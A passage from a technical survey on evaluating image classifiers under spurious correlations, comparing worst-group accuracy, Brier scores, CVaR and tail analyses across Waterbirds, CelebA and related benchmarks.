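and the worst-group Brier score is the highest BS_g. It is 0.9025 for A, 0.3025 for B and D, and 0.0499 for C. Together with the ordinary Brier score, it separates all four classifiers.

The group with the highest Brier score is not always the one with the lowest accuracy. Suppose a classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.55 on every image in one group. Its accuracy on that group is 100% and its Brier score is 0.2025. In another group, it gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on 90% of the images and 0.3 on the rest, for an accuracy of 90% and a Brier score of 0.049. The worst-group accuracy comes from the second group and the worst-group Brier score from the first, so a paper that gives both should name the groups.

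Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, trained classifiers to minimize this score. They look for a classifier with the lowest possible worst-group score, on the condition that no other classifier does at least as well on every group and better on one. The condition rules out making a classifier worse on one group merely to bring it level with another. Their algorithm works in rounds:

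1. Train a classifier to minimize a weighted sum of the group scores.
2. Find the groups whose score is no better than the lowest worst-group score reached so far.
3. Move weight to those groups and train again, keeping the best classifier found.

One of their experiments used HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 magnified photographs of seven types of skin lesion. The most common type makes up 67% of the images and the rarest about 1%. The groups were the seven diagnoses rather than combinations of a label and a spurious attribute. The Brier scores use the original formula, which gives values from 0 to 2.

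| Training | Mean Brier score over images | Brier score of the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.31 | 1.38 |
| Equal sampling of the groups | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Minimax | 0.49 | 0.56 |

A classifier that assigns equal probability to all seven diagnoses has a Brier score of 0.857 on every image. The ordinary network did considerably worse than this on its worst diagnosis, although its mean score was the best of the three methods. The much simpler method of equal sampling achieved 90% of the minimax algorithm's improvement on the worst diagnosis. The minimax algorithm lowered the score there by another 0.08 and reduced the difference between the best and worst diagnoses from 0.45 to 0.23, but it had the highest (worst) mean score.

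### Groups with a single label

A group defined by label and background contains only one label, which makes its Brier score hard to interpret. Suppose 100 blurred photographs with a land background look alike, and 80 show landbirds and 20 show waterbirds. The calibrated prediction for each is a 0.2 probability of "waterbird".

| Prediction for "waterbird" | Brier score, landbirds | Brier score, waterbirds | Mean |
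|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A prediction of 0.5 gets a better worst-group Brier score, even though it is less accurate as a probability. A measure that takes the maximum over groups with one label each can therefore give hedged predictions a better score, as CVaR does. Flattening A's predictions would also reduce its worst-group Brier score, from 0.9025 to 0.25.

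Martinez and colleagues explain this with a formula. If a model can represent any function and has unlimited data, its best prediction for an image is a weighted average of the groups' true class probabilities. A group counts for more if it has a larger weight in training or if such images are more common within it. When each group contains only one label, those probabilities are all 0 or 1. In the example, equal weights on landbirds and waterbirds give a best prediction of 0.5, regardless of how many of each there are.

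Calibration within such groups is even more misleading. Among waterbirds on land, the observed frequency of waterbirds is 100% by definition, so a predicted probability of 0.2 appears too low by 0.8. Among landbirds on land, the same prediction appears too high by 0.2. Any doubt counts as miscalibration, even when the photograph justifies it. Researchers should instead group images by the attribute alone. Among all 100 images on land, the predicted and observed frequencies of waterbirds are both 20%.

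However, the background-only classifier passes this check on both backgrounds as long as 95% of the birds match their background, and fails only when that share changes.

### Calibration across many attributes

Multicalibration extends the check by attribute to many overlapping groups. It requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies in every group and at every level of prediction. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2026) measured it on CelebA with a vision transformer trained to recognize blond hair, following a protocol from Hansen et al. (2024). The paper used 18 groups, each defined by one attribute other than hair colour, such as male, smiling or wearing glasses.

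Within each group, they sorted the images into bins by predicted probability and compared the mean prediction in each bin with the observed frequency of blond hair. They multiplied each difference by the bin's share of all images and reported the largest product. A bin with 1% of the images and a difference of 0.40 contributes 0.004, while one with 20% of the images and a difference of 0.03 contributes 0.006. A severe failure on a small group therefore may not affect the statistic. Without the weighting, the largest difference would often come from a bin with few images, where chance has a strong influence.

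The same paper applies CVaR directly to the squared error, though not on images. Futami and Fujisawa trained logistic regressions on 512 to 32,768 flight records to measure how far CVaR on the training data differs from CVaR on new data. They calculated CVaR over the worst 80%, 50%, 20% and 5% of cases. The difference shrank as the sample grew. It did not consistently increase for smaller fractions of worst cases, although their theoretical upper bound did.

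The CelebA experiment used the absolute error instead of the squared error and averaged it over the worst 80% of cases. A good classifier gets most of those images right, so the result is weak evidence about confident errors on a minority group. The experiment was also meant only to test bounds on the difference between training and new data, not to compare classifiers.

### Groups that differ in difficulty

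Another problem with grouping by attribute alone is that some groups are harder to predict than others. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined this with hospital records in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*. In one of their tasks, a model predicted which of 212,140 patients would die in hospital. The death rate was 0.6% among patients aged 30 to 44 and 4.1% among those aged 75 to 89. With few exceptions, groups with higher death rates had higher losses.

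They measured cross-entropy, but the Brier score behaves the same way. A model that predicts each group's death rate for every patient in that group would have a Brier score of 0.006 for the younger patients and 0.039 for the older ones. The score for the older group would be more than six times as high, making the model look worse for older patients even though it treats both groups the same way.

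CelebA has a similar imbalance. In the test set, 20.2% of the women and 2.3% of the men are blond, so always predicting the frequency of blond hair in each group gives a Brier score of 0.161 for women and 0.023 for men. Suppose a classifier scores 0.05 on women and 0.02 on men. It improves on these reference scores by 69% for women but only 12% for men, even though its raw score is worse for women. The smaller improvement for men agrees with the usual finding that CelebA classifiers fail on blond men.

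Pfohl and colleagues tried a correction of this kind in one version of their robust training. They took each group's loss and subtracted the loss of a model that always predicts the group's outcome rate. For the Brier score, this reference loss is o(1 − o), where o is the frequency of the outcome in the group. In a group with a single label, o is 0 or 1, so the reference loss is 0 and subtracting it changes nothing. The correction therefore works only for groups formed by attribute.

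The correction accounts for how common the outcome is, but not for how predictable it is from the available data. If the photographs of one group are blurred, even the best classifier will have a higher Brier score on that group. Martinez and colleagues split each group's score into the lowest value any classifier could reach on that group and the excess over it, and only the excess is due to the classifier. Calculating the excess requires the true probabilities, which are unknown for real photographs.

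Pfohl and colleagues compared ordinary training on all patients with separate models for each group, balanced sampling and several forms of robust training. They used five prediction tasks from three databases and grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity. With few exceptions, the alternatives did no better than ordinary training, either overall or for the worst group. When they predicted deaths with patients grouped by age, robust training made the results worse, especially for younger patients, and the version with the correction did the least harm. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that better results for a disadvantaged group may require more data or less noise in the prediction problem.

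These results come from demographic groups in patient records, where the outcome is uncertain even with all the available information. They are compatible with the large gains from Group DRO on Waterbirds, where the bird is usually visible but the network does not use it.

### What published comparisons report

Papers on spurious correlations mostly report worst-group accuracy and average accuracy. For example, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) reports both as its main results, along with the gap between them on most datasets.

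| Dataset | ERM, average / worst group | New method, average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 72.6 | 95.1 / 92.2 |
| CelebA | 95.6 / 47.2 | 92.3 / 84.4 |
| CheXpert | 90.8 / 22.0 | 79.9 / 73.6 |

All errors count equally in these figures, although the method depends on the network's uncertainty. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the sum of the results gives the class probabilities. The uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the same sum. With two classes, evidence of 18 and 0 gives the first class a probability of 0.95, with an uncertainty of 0.1. Evidence of 189 and 9 gives the same probability, but an uncertainty of 0.01.

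The method then retrains the network's last layer, giving correctly classified images a weight of 1 and misclassified images a weight equal to their uncertainty. By the formula Ye and colleagues use, uncertainty cannot exceed 1, so an error never counts for more than a correct prediction, although they say the method gives errors more weight. A confident error like those of A would have a weight of at most 0.1. The high worst-group accuracy shows that the whole procedure works, but the retraining also samples the classes equally, which by itself improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

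On CheXpert, the new method still misclassifies 26% of the worst group. A hospital would want to know whether it makes these errors with low enough confidence for a doctor to catch them, and accuracy does not measure confidence.

Martinez and colleagues report accuracy and Brier scores for the worst group, Jones and colleagues report group accuracy at each confidence threshold, and Futami and Fujisawa report how much the CVaR of the squared error differs between training data and new data. Calculating worst-group accuracy, CVaR and the Brier score for the same classifiers would require no further training, only a file with the label, the spurious attribute and the predicted probabilities for each test image. With that file, other researchers could also choose a different α or form different groups.

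## Which images make up the tail, and what the measures miss

CVaR cannot distinguish classifiers A and C from the previous section, even though A misclassifies only minority images and C only majority images. To tell them apart, we have to look at which images have high losses. If most of them belong to a minority group, a high CVaR suggests a spurious correlation. But wrong labels, blurred photographs or a rare class can also cause high losses.

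### Precision and recall of the tail

Two numbers describe how far the tail overlaps with a group. Precision is the share of the tail that belongs to the group, and recall is the share of the group that is in the tail. If the tail makes up a share α of all images and the group a share w, then

α · precision = w · recall,

because both sides equal the share of images that are in the tail and in the group. A tail chosen at random would have an average precision of w and an average recall of α. The enrichment compares the actual tail with this baseline:

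enrichment = precision / w = recall / α.

Precision cannot exceed w/α, and recall cannot exceed α/w. The worst 5% of the CelebA test set, for example, contains 998 images. Even if these include all 180 blond men, precision is only 18%, although enrichment is 20. Precision can therefore be low just because the tail is much larger than the group.

For classifier A at α = 5%, precision and recall are both 100%. For classifier C, both are 0.

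Measuring precision requires group labels only for the images in the tail, or about 290 of the 5,794 images in the Waterbirds test set if the tail is the worst 5%. Measuring recall also requires the size of the group, which can be estimated from a random sample. The same sample helps with interpreting precision, because a high share of forest backgrounds in the tail is informative only if forests are less common elsewhere.

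### The errors of an ordinary network

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports precision and recall for the images that its method, JTT, emphasizes. JTT stops training a first network before it can fit every image, then trains a second network with extra weight on the training images that the first misclassifies. Under zero-one loss, these images, called the error set, are the tail when α equals the first network's training error rate.

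| Dataset | Worst group | Share of training images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |

The error set contains nearly all of the worst group, but most of the images in the set come from other groups. Liu and colleagues also report each group's enrichment. Multiplying a group's enrichment by its share of the training set gives its approximate share of the error set.

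| Group | Enrichment | Share of error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 15.92 | 19% |
| Landbird on water | 6.97 | 27% |
| Waterbird on water | 2.40 | 53% |
| Landbird on land | 0.02 | 1% |
| Blond man | 10.44 | 9% |
| Blond woman | 5.42 | 76% |
| Non-blond man | 0.32 | 13% |
| Non-blond woman | 0.01 | under 1% |

More than half of the Waterbirds error set consists of waterbirds on water, where the background points to the right label. Blond women make up three quarters of the CelebA error set. The researchers suspect that class imbalance is the cause, and that the network tends to miss waterbirds and blond people regardless of the spurious attribute. Only 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds, and only 15% of the CelebA ones show blond people.

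These images still helped the second network. When the researchers removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy (WGA) fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. WGA fell only to 86% when they instead replaced each image in the set with a random one from the same group, so the mix of groups mattered much more than the particular images.

Half of the images in the Waterbirds test set have a misleading background. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri fine-tuned a small network, MobileNetV3, five times and reported its mean accuracy on each group. Combined with the group sizes, these accuracies imply that 59% of the errors are landbirds on water and 34% are waterbirds on land, so the two minority groups account for 93% of the errors. The worst group, waterbirds on land, accounts for only about a third because it is much smaller than the other minority group.

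Mansouri also fitted a rule, without using background labels, that selects a high-loss tenth of one class. In three of five runs, it selected landbirds. The reported average over all five runs implies that about 97% of the landbirds selected in those three runs were on water, compared with 50% of all test landbirds.

### The tail during CVaR training

Liu and colleagues also tracked the tail while they trained networks to minimize CVaR. For each dataset they used the α that gave the highest WGA on the validation set.

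On Waterbirds, this α was 20%. The recall of waterbirds on land fell to 20% at some points in training, the same as would be expected from a random fifth of the images. The paper reports a precision between 1% and 10%. The upper figure is puzzling, because 56 waterbirds on land can make up at most 5.8% of a tail of 959 images.

On CelebA, α was 0.852%, exactly the share of blond men in the training set, so the tail could have contained all the blond men and nobody else. It contained only 13% of them (its recall). Precision must also be 13%, because the tail and the group are the same size. Blond men were about 15 times as common in the tail as in the whole training set, but 87% of the tail was other people.

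The tail changes as the network learns, because once the network improves on the images with the highest losses, others take their place. The JTT paper describes an experiment that imitated this by updating the error set during the second network's training. WGA on Waterbirds was 77.1% with an update every 10 passes through the data and 72.1% with one every 20, but 86.8% with one every 30 and 88.6% with one every 50. A finished classifier has a fixed tail on a given test set, so this is more of a problem for CVaR as a training objective than as a measure.

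### Wrong labels and ambiguous images

An image with a wrong label can have a loss of 0.9025, the same as one of A's confident errors, even though the classifier identifies the object correctly.

An ambiguous image usually has a lower loss than a mislabeled image or one that the classifier gets confidently wrong. If 60% of similar images show waterbirds, a calibrated classifier predicts "waterbird" with probability 0.6, and its squared error is 0.16 if the image shows a waterbird and 0.36 if it shows a landbird. Ambiguous images can still fill much of the tail if the classifier makes few confident errors.

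Even when few labels are wrong, mislabeled images can make up most of a small tail. If 0.5% of the CelebA test labels were wrong, about 100 images would be mislabeled, enough to fill more than half of the worst 0.9%, which contains 180 images.

Wrong labels can also distort WGA, because the label helps to define the group. If an annotator records a dark-haired man as blond, he is counted among the blond men. An error rate of 0.5% among the 7,535 men recorded as non-blond would produce about 38 such errors, equivalent to about a fifth of the group of 180 blond men. These images would also raise the measured precision of the tail, because they would count as minority images with high losses.

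### Discarding the highest losses

In the *DORO* paper, Zhai and colleagues tested whether outliers harm CVaR training, using 5,049 training records from COMPAS and measuring accuracy on four overlapping groups defined by race and sex. On the original data, CVaR training gave lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM. Accuracy also jumped up and down during training while the loss fell steadily, so a failure to minimize the loss does not explain the instability.

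The researchers then trained a network by ERM and removed the 200 records with the highest loss. They repeated this four more times, with a new network each time. CVaR training was stable and accurate on the remaining 4,049 records. Flipping 20% of the labels in this cleaned set barely affected ERM but badly harmed CVaR training.

The flipped labels are clearer evidence than the removed records, which were not necessarily faulty. ERM reached only about 69% accuracy on COMPAS, so many of the removed people probably had correct records but outcomes that were hard to predict. Removing them may therefore have tested the effect of ambiguous cases as much as that of outliers.

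The proposed remedy, DORO, sorts the losses in each training batch, discards the highest share ε and minimizes CVaR on the rest. For the ten losses used earlier to define CVaR, ordinary CVaR at α = 20% is 0.65. With ε = 10%, DORO discards the loss of 0.81 and averages the worst 20% of the other nine:

(0.49 + 0.8 × 0.16) / 1.8 ≈ 0.34.

On CelebA with 16 overlapping groups, worst-group accuracy averaged over ten runs was 53.9% with ERM, 66.4% with CVaR and 72.2% with the DORO version of CVaR. In a separate comparison with ε = 1%, DORO reduced the standard deviation of average accuracy between training passes from 11.5 to 4.0 points. Worst-group accuracy remained unstable, although its standard deviation fell from 21.5 to 16.8 points.

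DORO can discard minority images, because they too can have the highest losses. The smallest of the 16 groups makes up about 0.8% of the data, so an ε of 1% is large enough to discard the whole group. With α fixed at 20%, worst-group accuracy peaked at ε = 0.5% and fell at higher values. Zhai and colleagues suggest that about 0.5% of CelebA images are outliers. The fall could also mean that DORO discarded useful minority images, but the paper does not report which images it discarded. DORO chooses what to discard separately in each batch, so an image discarded once can still influence training later.

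Their theory has a similar limit. They prove that the worst group's loss on clean data is at most the larger of two quantities: three times the DORO loss, and

(3σ/α) · √(ε / (1 − ε)),

where α is the share of the smallest group and σ² is an upper limit on the mean of the squared losses. With α = 0.8% and ε = 0.5%, this expression is about 27σ. For classifier A, σ would have to be at least 0.20, so the bound exceeds 5, while squared error cannot exceed 1. When outliers are nearly as numerous as the smallest group, the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

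Discarding high losses is riskier in evaluation than in training. If a researcher discards the worst 5% of A's losses before calculating CVaR at 5%, the result falls from 0.9025 to 0.0025 and no longer reflects A's complete failure on minority images. Inspecting those images would be better, since a person can see whether the label or the classifier is wrong.

### Wrong labels in Waterbirds

The three mislabelled species in Waterbirds that Jo and colleagues mention are landbirds recorded as waterbirds. When one of these birds appears in front of a forest, it counts as a waterbird on land. A classifier that recognizes it as a landbird therefore makes an "error" in what is usually the worst group.

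Correcting the labels raised WGA by 4.3 points for the researchers' own method, from 90.8% to 95.1%, and by 3.5 points for Group DRO. These gains are larger than many of the differences between leading methods. They probably reflect both cleaner training data and fairer scoring, which the comparison does not separate.

Some errors on Waterbirds have nothing to do with the background. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a WGA of 85.6% for an ordinary network trained and tested on images with the backgrounds removed. Its errors must have other causes, such as difficult birds, wrong labels or the smaller number of waterbirds. The researchers describe this score as a ceiling, but several methods exceed it on the full images, and the researchers suggest this may be a sign of overfitting to the benchmark.

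### What the results of CVaR training suggest

If the tail consisted mostly of the worst group, training on CVaR should achieve much of what Group DRO achieves with group labels. The table gives average accuracy and WGA in per cent, with the 2021 results from *Just Train Twice* and the 2025 results from Liu, Liu and colleagues.

| Training | Waterbirds, 2021 | Waterbirds, 2025 | CelebA, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
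| ERM | 97.3 / 72.6 | 90.7 / 64.9 | 95.6 / 47.2 |
| CVaR | 96.0 / 75.9 | 90.7 / 73.1 | 82.5 / 64.4 |
| JTT | 93.3 / 86.7 | 89.5 / 86.4 | 88.0 / 81.1 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 / 91.4 | 93.2 / 87.2 | 92.9 / 88.9 |

In the 2025 comparison, CVaR training raised WGA on Waterbirds by eight points without lowering average accuracy. This closed 37% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO, compared with only 18% in 2021. Two other methods that use group labels, giving rare groups more weight (89.3%) and DFR (89.7%), did slightly better than Group DRO in 2025.

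The 2025 gain is also uncertain, because the standard deviation was 7.1 points for CVaR and 1.5 for ERM. If the scores are normally distributed, about one CVaR run in eight would score lower than an ERM run. On four versions of MetaShift, mean WGA was almost the same for CVaR (67.5%) and ERM (67.3%).

Choosing the training settings also requires group labels. *Just Train Twice* reports that the WGA of CVaR training fell from 75.9% to 62.0% on Waterbirds and from 64.4% to 36.1% on CelebA when the settings were chosen by average validation accuracy instead of WGA.

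Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, tested a similar method that minimizes the average loss of images whose loss is above a threshold. They chose the setting with the best minority accuracy from the five with the best overall accuracy. The method's accuracy on the minority group was higher than ERM's on Waterbirds (65% compared with 60%) but lower on CelebA (39% compared with 45%). Group DRO reached 83% and 80%. Lokhande and colleagues object that training only on high-loss images discards much of the data and harms overall accuracy. Their results do not show this harm, since the method's average accuracy was one point above ERM's on both datasets.

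They also proposed a method that combines high losses with group labels for about 10% of the training images. It assigns the unlabelled images to groups to maximise the weighted loss, while keeping each group close to its estimated share. Minority accuracy was 65% on Waterbirds and 49% on CelebA, so the partial labels helped only on CelebA.

These modest gains are consistent with a tail that contains many images from other groups, but they do not prove it. Liu, Liu and colleagues also tested a version of Waterbirds with no minority images in the training set, so the precision of the training tail was zero. CVaR training still reached a WGA of 58.0%, compared with 46.4% for ERM and 56.5% for Group DRO. At least part of its benefit must therefore come from something other than minority images in the tail, perhaps the extra weight on difficult waterbirds.

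### Replacing the background

A classifier can also depend on the background for images it gets right, but these images have low losses, so they don't appear in the tail. To find them, Mansouri changed the backgrounds of all 5,794 Waterbirds test images and classified the images again with the five fine-tuned networks.

Each bird was cut out and pasted onto four backgrounds from training images, two of the same type as the original and two of the opposite type. The same-type images are the control, because accuracy would fall on them too if cutting and pasting caused errors. Both sets use the same birds, outlines and labels, and inpainting filled about 4% of the visible area in each. The table shows mean accuracy.

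| Group | Original | Same type | Opposite type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 98.9% | 99.3% | 72.6% |
| Landbird on water | 71.3% | 72.3% | 99.2% |
| Waterbird on land | 42.3% | 40.6% | 92.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 92.0% | 93.2% | 40.6% |

For waterbirds on water, accuracy hardly changed from 92% with another water background (the control) but fell to 40.6% with a land background. This difference of 52.6 points between the two backgrounds is strong evidence that these networks relied on the background, even in a group with high accuracy. With a land background, the networks misclassified 56.4% of the birds they had previously classified correctly, compared with 3.3% in the control.

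High confidence gave only limited protection against a change of background. Of the half of these correctly classified birds with the highest confidence, 41.8% were misclassified when placed on a land background, compared with 0.7% in the control. These birds count as successes under CVaR and the Brier score because their losses on the original images are low. Loss-CVaR at a small α would instead select waterbirds on land, the group with the highest mean loss, for which changing the background improves accuracy.

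However, WGA on the ordinary test set would have exposed the networks' failure without any new images. The networks correctly classify 42.3% of the original waterbirds on land, close to the 40.6% for waterbirds moved from water to land. The experiment adds evidence about the cause and identifies which birds' correct classifications depend on the background.

The evidence comes from a single-author preprint that tested one type of small network, mainly on one benchmark. The five training runs use the same test birds, so their agreement does not show that the result holds for other data. Waterbirds also suits this test unusually well because its images were already composites. In ordinary photographs, a new background may not match the lighting, shadows or scale, so a same-type control is essential. Some cues, such as a person's gender in CelebA, are much harder to change without altering the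 rest of the image.

### Combinations that are absent from the test set

WGA could show the failure because the test set contains waterbirds on land. If the test set had contained only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, the original accuracies in the table would give an average accuracy of 97.4% and a WGA of 92.0%. Neither score would show that the same networks have an accuracy of 42.3% on waterbirds on land.

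Two classifiers that give identical probabilities on every test image have the same accuracy, WGA, CVaR and Brier score, however the images are grouped and whatever α is. Yet one may recognize birds and the other only backgrounds. They would differ on a waterbird in a forest, but if the test set contains no such image, no measure calculated from those probabilities can show the difference.

A larger random sample helps only if the combination occurs in the population the images come from. If it makes up 0.1% of that population, a random test set of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no example. About 3,000 images give a 95% chance of at least one, and estimating accuracy on the combination takes far more. If every image comes from a hospital that never X-rays patients lying down, no sample, however large, will include such an X-ray.

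Replacing backgrounds or collecting photographs elsewhere can supply a missing combination of class and cue, but only for cues that someone has thought to vary. The same limit applies to missing parts of a group, such as blond men with glasses.
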